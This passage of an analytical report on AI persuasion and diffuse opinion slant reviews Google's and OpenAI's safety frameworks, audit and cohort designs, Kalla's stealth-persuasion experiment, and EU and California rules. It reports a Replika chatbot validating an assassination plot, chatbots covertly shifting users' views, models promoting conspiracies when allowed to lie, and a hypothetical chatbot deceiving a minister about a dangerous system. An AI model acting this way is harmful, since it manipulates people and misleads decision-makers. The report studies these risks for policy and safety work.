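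All of this evidence concerns the models' output. The users were scripts, which don't lose interest, change the subject or consult friends as real people might, and the companies have since released newer models. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data links such conversations to people's later actions. Their main real-world example is a man who plotted to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. He came to believe the chatbot was an angelic being. It validated his fantasy without explicitly advocating terrorism, and he might have attempted the attack without it.

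Individual cases can't show whether chatbots make people more likely to commit attacks, however many cases accumulate. In a hypothetical example, a million people have intense relationships with chatbots, and ten of them would commit a serious attack in a given year even without chatbots. If the chatbots doubled the risk, there would be twenty attacks. Investigators would probably find disturbing conversations on all twenty attackers' phones, but they couldn't tell which ten attacks the chatbots had caused. If the chatbots had no effect, investigators might still find such conversations on the phones of all ten attackers.

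Ten additional attackers would add very little to the total in person-points, at most 1,000 if each moved across the whole scale. The harm they caused would depend on what they had access to. For most, that would be a knife or a car, but for one it might be a virus laboratory where they work or the controls of a powerful AI system.

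## Testing and restricting AI influence

Companies learn about influence operations and troubling conversations only after they have released a model. Most of their pre-release tests measure how much a model can sway one person in one conversation. Current laws mainly address open or deliberate persuasion. An assistant that slightly shifts the opinions of millions could pass these tests and comply with most of these laws.

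### Google's manipulation threshold

Google's safety rules for AI include a list of "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm without precautions. The first version of the rules appeared in May 2024, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The third version added manipulation to the list, as Flynn, King and Dragan announced in September 2025 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and severe additional harm can reasonably be expected.

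This definition fits the minister who consults a chatbot about suspending an AI system, but it fits a slanted assistant badly. Google classes manipulation as a form of misuse, so an unintended slant doesn't count. A shift of 1 point isn't substantial for any one user, even if the total effect across all users is large. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) also ties the level to "direct human-AI interactions", which leaves out people who only read what others have written with an assistant.

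In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It set them for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. A lower threshold would suit diffuse influence better, because the harm to each person is small.

Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation level, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and that society can defend itself. Slow harm leaves more time to respond only if somebody is measuring it. The harm may also not always be slow, since a minister might have to decide within days of an accident.

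Google models its tests on the nine DeepMind studies of policy, finance and health. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause participants serious harm, so they looked for small harms, which they say may add up to large-scale harm to society. That is a sensible reason to measure small effects, though the tests cover only one conversation per person.

Akbulut and colleagues also argue that automated benchmarks can't replace human participants. DarkBench, for example, can measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking. But manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, and in the DeepMind studies the number of attempts did not reliably predict success.

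Google now tests models against the threshold as part of its release procedure. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the new model against the manipulation level and has a section on testing by outside evaluators. Its chapter on how well safeguards resist misuse has separate sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation. King names deeply held personal beliefs, audio, video, images and AI agents as the next subjects for Google's research. All of these would make the tests of direct interaction more realistic, but would not lengthen the exposure.

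### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. At the highest risk level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 with *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. To address persuasion, it now relies on its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

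OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It did not say which of these criteria persuasion fails. Diffuse influence could easily fail two of them. It is hard to measure, and if most of the effect fades within months, it is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. A slow influence could therefore do a great deal of harm in total and still not be tracked.

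Harmful manipulation returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The document lists it as one of four systemic risks but describes the company's approach to it as exploratory. It sets three capability levels for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. Its example of severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A gradual change in public opinion isn't a single incident, so it would hardly fit that example even if its consequences were worse.

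OpenAI argues that monitoring after release protects against influence operations better than testing models beforehand. The operations it has caught support this, because the most successful ones reached people through real news outlets and unwitting local researchers, which no test of the model would have predicted. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects that turning this ability into real influence will be harder. If they are right, high scores on persuasion tests predict harm poorly.

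The case against OpenAI's choice is that monitoring can catch a customer who runs fake accounts, but not a slant that the company itself has introduced, because every user's conversation then looks normal. Monitoring also misses models that people have downloaded, and the developer can't withdraw such a model if it turns out to be unusually persuasive.

Tests before release also require few resources. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, needed only six days and 1,500 people to find that a chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points. A developer could run the same test on each new model. The result would show whether the new model was much more persuasive than the last, though it wouldn't predict an election. OpenAI argues well for monitoring but gives weak reasons for using it instead of tests.

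The policy could change again. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The two events that prompted the decision both concerned hacking, so neither gave the company a new reason to track persuasion.

### Auditing an assistant's default slant

The cheapest test for diffuse influence needs no human participants. An auditor asks an assistant thousands of ordinary questions, without telling it to take a side, and scores which way the answers lean. If the answers to 2,500 questions should split evenly between two sides, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a departure of about 3 percentage points, which is too small for a user to notice.

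Auditors need to test the finished product, not only the underlying model. The slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in X's explanations of posts came from one line in Grok's instructions, so a test of Grok without that line would have missed it. Auditors should also test in several languages, repeat the tests after every update, and count how often an assistant brings up or leaves out particular subjects and facts.

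An audit measures what people are exposed to, not whether it changes their views. In the laboratory, slanted autocomplete shifted people's views roughly as much as open persuasion did, but the slant was strong. Only longer tests on people can show how much a weak slant matters.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

Kalla (2026) ran one such test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

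The secret arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. With a standard deviation of 25 points, these effects equal 0.85 and 9 points, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

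This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a hidden slant builds up into a large change in each user. The estimate is 0.85 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 2.1 if the three groups were equal in size and people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8. In the decay model, a daily push of 0.1 point would have produced 2.7 points after eight weeks, which is above that range, and a final level of 3.3 points. The estimate implies a daily push of about 0.03 points and a final level of about 1 point.

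If the estimate of 1 percentage point is right, a chatbot with 10 million users would still change 100,000 answers. A campaign would need about 480,000 people to agree to an open conversation to change as many. But the true effect could also be zero, in which case the comparison would not hold.

The result also depends on how often people discussed economic policy with the chatbot. Those who seldom did would have received few arguments, so a slant on a subject they ask about every day might have a larger effect. Kalla also assigned individuals, so the result doesn't include what users of a slanted chatbot would pass on to one another.

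### Cohorts, updates and whole communities

Eight weeks is too short to reveal the kind of change that early access to entertainment television seems to have caused in Italian children. To detect that, researchers need to follow the same people for years. They could recruit a cohort of 10-year-olds before most of them use AI heavily, then measure their reading, their interest in politics and later their opinions. The weakness of this design is that children who use AI heavily may differ from the others to begin with. If neighbouring school districts bought different assistants because of price, researchers could compare the districts, much as they compared towns with and without Fox News.

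Companies could get results faster by randomly choosing which users receive an update first. If an audit had found that the old and new versions leaned differently, a survey of both groups would show how much that difference affected users. This design would miss any slant the two versions share, because it would affect both groups equally.

To measure the influence people pass on to one another, researchers have to assign whole communities to different levels of access. They could give free access to an assistant to no one in some towns, a quarter of residents in others and three-quarters in the rest. Comparing users with non-users in the same town would show the direct effect, and comparing non-users across towns would show the indirect effect, because any difference between them must come from their neighbours.

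Deliberately adding a slant would raise an ethical problem in any of these experiments. Researchers could avoid this problem by removing the slant for half the users of an assistant that already leans one way. But when researchers tested X's algorithm, switching it on changed users' opinions, and switching it off did not change them back. Removing a slant could therefore have less effect than the slant had when people first encountered it.

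A company that runs such tests on its own users also learns which version of its product shifts their opinions most. That knowledge would be valuable to anyone who wanted to influence those users. Outside researchers should therefore have access to the results, and companies should publish their test plans before they start.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a year with a slanted assistant moves opinions by half a point out of 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is

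2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ shift)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's figures imply a standard deviation of about 25 points. Dividing 25 by 0.5 gives 50, which squared is 2,500. Each group then needs about 39,200 people, or 78,400 in total.

Surveying people before and after makes the test much more efficient, because researchers can then allow for the fact that participants disagreed from the start. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is 0.8, the required sample falls by 64%. Other complications push it up again:

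| Design | Total number of people |
|---|---|
| One survey at the end | 78,400 |
| Surveys before and after | 28,200 |
| Surveys before and after, and a quarter of participants drop out | 37,600 |
| Surveys before and after, and only half of the treatment group uses the assistant | 113,000 |
| Surveys before and after in whole towns, with 100 people in each | 84,000, in about 840 towns |

The fourth figure is high because the average shift halves when half of the group ignores the assistant, and detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people. The last row assumes that 2% of the remaining variation in opinion lies between towns. This makes opinions within a town slightly alike, so each additional resident provides less new information.

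Few academic teams could recruit 28,200 people for a year, but a company with 100 million users would need only about one in 3,500 of them. The main obstacle to such a test is therefore lack of access to the product, and companies or regulators could fix that.

To support a claim that a product is safe, researchers have to choose the largest shift they would accept and show that the true effect is smaller. Failing to detect an effect isn't enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a limit of 3.7 points in their study of AI labels. That was reasonable for comparing labels, but an assistant that kept its users 3.3 points from where they would otherwise be could pass the same test. Showing that a shift is below 0.5 points would take about 31,000 people, each surveyed before and after.

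### What the laws cover

The EU has the most detailed rules, and they fit deliberate persuasion better than diffuse influence:

| Rule | Status | Deliberate persuasion | Slant that nobody intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Covered if it is manipulative or deceptive and likely to cause significant harm | Covered in theory, very hard to prove |
| AI Act, Article 50 | In force since August 2026 | Users must know that they are dealing with AI | Same notice, no information about slant |
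| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Covered, including attempts on high-level decision-makers | Mostly outside |
| Political advertising regulation | In force since October 2025 | Paid political advertisements, but not chatbots | Outside |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Mostly outside | Outside |

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, whether distortion is the aim or only the effect. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that persuades with accurate facts does not meet the first condition, however one-sided its selection of facts.

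The harm condition is even harder to apply to diffuse influence, because nobody suffers significant harm from a 1-point shift in their opinion of an economic policy. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, and harm to a group also counts, so a regulator could argue that many small shifts add up. But the regulator would need the kind of evidence that only very large tests provide. The condition is easier to apply to the minister's case. If a developer's chatbot deceived the minister into leaving a dangerous system running, harm to the public would count as well as harm to the minister.

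Akbulut and colleagues count an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself. They chose this definition, which is broader than Article 5's, partly because testers need to find manipulation before anyone gets hurt. The definition works better for testing than for punishment, because a court would have to decide whether a particular appeal to fear bypassed reason or gave a good reason to be afraid.

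The Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their obligations under the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must assess, and covers attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It is the only rule in the table that names both dangers compared here. It is also fairly weak, because the distortion has to be strategic, which excludes most accidental slants, and companies have considerable freedom in how they measure the risk. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of how it follows the Code, but OpenAI has not set any levels for manipulation.

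The political advertising regulation requires advertisers to label political advertisements and name their sponsors. If they use personal data to choose recipients, they must explain the main criteria. They may not profile people by sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, so it does not require a company to disclose that its assistant favours a party in its answers.

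California's law addresses people's attachment to chatbots that act as friends or partners. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is not human if users might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. These measures could reduce heavy use by lonely or vulnerable people, which might limit a companion's influence on their opinions. The law doesn't restrict what companions say about politics.

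### Telling people who wants to persuade them

Article 50 rests on the idea that people will be more careful if they know they are talking to a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in Britain the week before it took effect. Participants discussed policy issues with a chatbot that presented itself as part of a campaign. A third saw no label, another third saw a prominent EU-style label on AI-generated content, and the rest saw both the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its purpose.

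| What people saw | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group realised this, including those without a label. The instructions gave participants new information and halved the effect. They also made participants argue back more and support stronger penalties for the campaign.

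This result is more encouraging than the failure of warnings about slanted autocomplete. One likely reason is that the card named the exact position the chatbot would take, so people knew which claims to doubt. Another is that people can argue with a chatbot more easily than with a suggestion that becomes part of their own sentence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests a short lesson can help too. But even with the instructions on the screen, the chatbot moved people by 6.3 points, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may stop paying attention to such cards after seeing many of them.

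Disclosure is therefore a good remedy for campaigns that use chatbots openly. Dishonest operators would lie about their purpose, so regulators would have to check the chatbot's instructions. If an assistant leans one way by accident, there is no purpose to disclose. Its developer could instead publish audit results, such as "answers on gun control favour stricter laws", but nobody has shown that users would take notice of them.

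### Limiting what a persuader can use

Restrictions on personal data would barely weaken persuasive conversations, because such data contributed less than 5% of the effect in the UK experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Such restrictions do more to hinder harassers, who need to find out where their targets live, and operators of fake personas, who need to know how a community talks.

A ban on training models to persuade would cover only some of the most persuasive systems. GPT-4o became considerably more persuasive between two versions, though OpenAI had presumably trained both for general usefulness. Small groups could also ignore the ban and adapt open models to persuade, so it would restrain responsible companies most.

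Rules about how a model may argue could work better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that coached human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A developer could impose similar limits when a conversation turns to an election, but people who had asked for detail would then get slower and shorter answers.

Another option is to require AI models to be accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. When allowed to lie, the models could raise belief in the theories substantially, as well as lower it. When the researchers told the models to give only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting the theories. Later corrections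 also reversed the increase in belief.

Requiring a model to be accurate works well against conspiracy theories because little true evidence supports them. On most policy questions, a model can find plenty of facts for either side. In the UK experiments, inaccurate claims did not make the model more persuasive on such questions, so an accuracy rule would leave people better informed without making the model much less persuasive.

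### Fake crowds and too few suppliers

Platforms can reduce synthetic consensus and automated harassment by finding accounts that share an operator. This targets the concealment that a fake crowd depends on, so nobody has to judge whether the posts are true. But even an accurate detector will wrongly flag many accounts if most are real. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 10 million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 9,000 fake accounts and about 99,900 real ones. Deleting them all would silence many more people than the operator could. The platform would do better to investigate flagged accounts further, and perhaps make their posts less prominent in the meantime.

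Having several suppliers helps against diffuse influence only if their assistants lean in different directions. The slants of five equally popular assistants would partly cancel out if they were independent, making the typical slant of the whole market 55% smaller than a single assistant's. If the correlation between their slants were 0.8, it would be only 8% smaller. Models learn from much of the same text, so a high correlation is plausible. Regulators who want competition to protect public opinion should check how similar the assistants' answers are as well as how many companies sell them.

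Competition could also lead companies to advertise their assistants' politics, and people might then choose one that agreed with them, as viewers of cable news do. Average opinion would shift less, but each side would hear less that challenged it. A government department could use several suppliers more safely if staff put the same question to assistants from two or three developers before a major decision. If the answers differed, the minister would know that the question needed more work, though assistants that agreed could still share the same slant.

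### Who decides what is neutral

Any rule against slant needs a standard to measure it by. Suppose that after an accident, 80% of the engineers who know an AI system want to suspend it, while the public is evenly split. If an assistant gives both sides equal space, it matches public opinion but understates the experts' agreement. If it follows the experts instead, it looks biased to half the public. An auditor could accurately call either approach slanted, depending on whether the standard is expert or public opinion.

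Governments would like to define neutrality in their own favour. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered US agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma that models must not favour, a choice that opponents could reasonably call partisan. State control of the news in China already affects what models say, which shows how much worse this could become. A law that let officials define neutral answers would give them the same power over public opinion that people fear in AI companies.

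Some standards avoid the problem by requiring only consistency. An assistant should not change an author's position when it edits a post, and it should judge a scandal by the same tests whichever party is involved. Auditors can check both without deciding who is right about gun control. These standards would catch many slants, but they would miss an assistant that treats both parties alike and rarely mentions AI accidents.

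Measuring slant is also less of a threat to free expression than banning it. A company has a legitimate interest in deciding what its product says, and its users have an interest in hearing it. Some users will want an assistant with religious or socialist views, just as some readers want newspapers with such views. Requiring companies to allow audits and publish the results would leave these choices open. The argument for stricter rules is stronger when an assistant has few competitors or has an undisclosed position that its supplier chose on purpose.

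The remaining objection is that rules against persuasion could deprive people of useful information. The evidence suggests that AI persuades largely by supplying facts, and people often should change their minds when they learn new facts. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, AI used the same ability to correct false beliefs as to promote them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. A company that trained its models never to change anyone's mind would lose these benefits, and its models would have to withhold relevant facts from people who asked for them.

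Simon therefore separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction is sensible for deciding which conversations to forbid. It works less well for slant, because a reader can inspect the facts in an answer but not the ones the assistant left out. A minister who checks all 20 facts in a chatbot's case for leaving a system running may find them all true and still not learn about the two earlier accidents.
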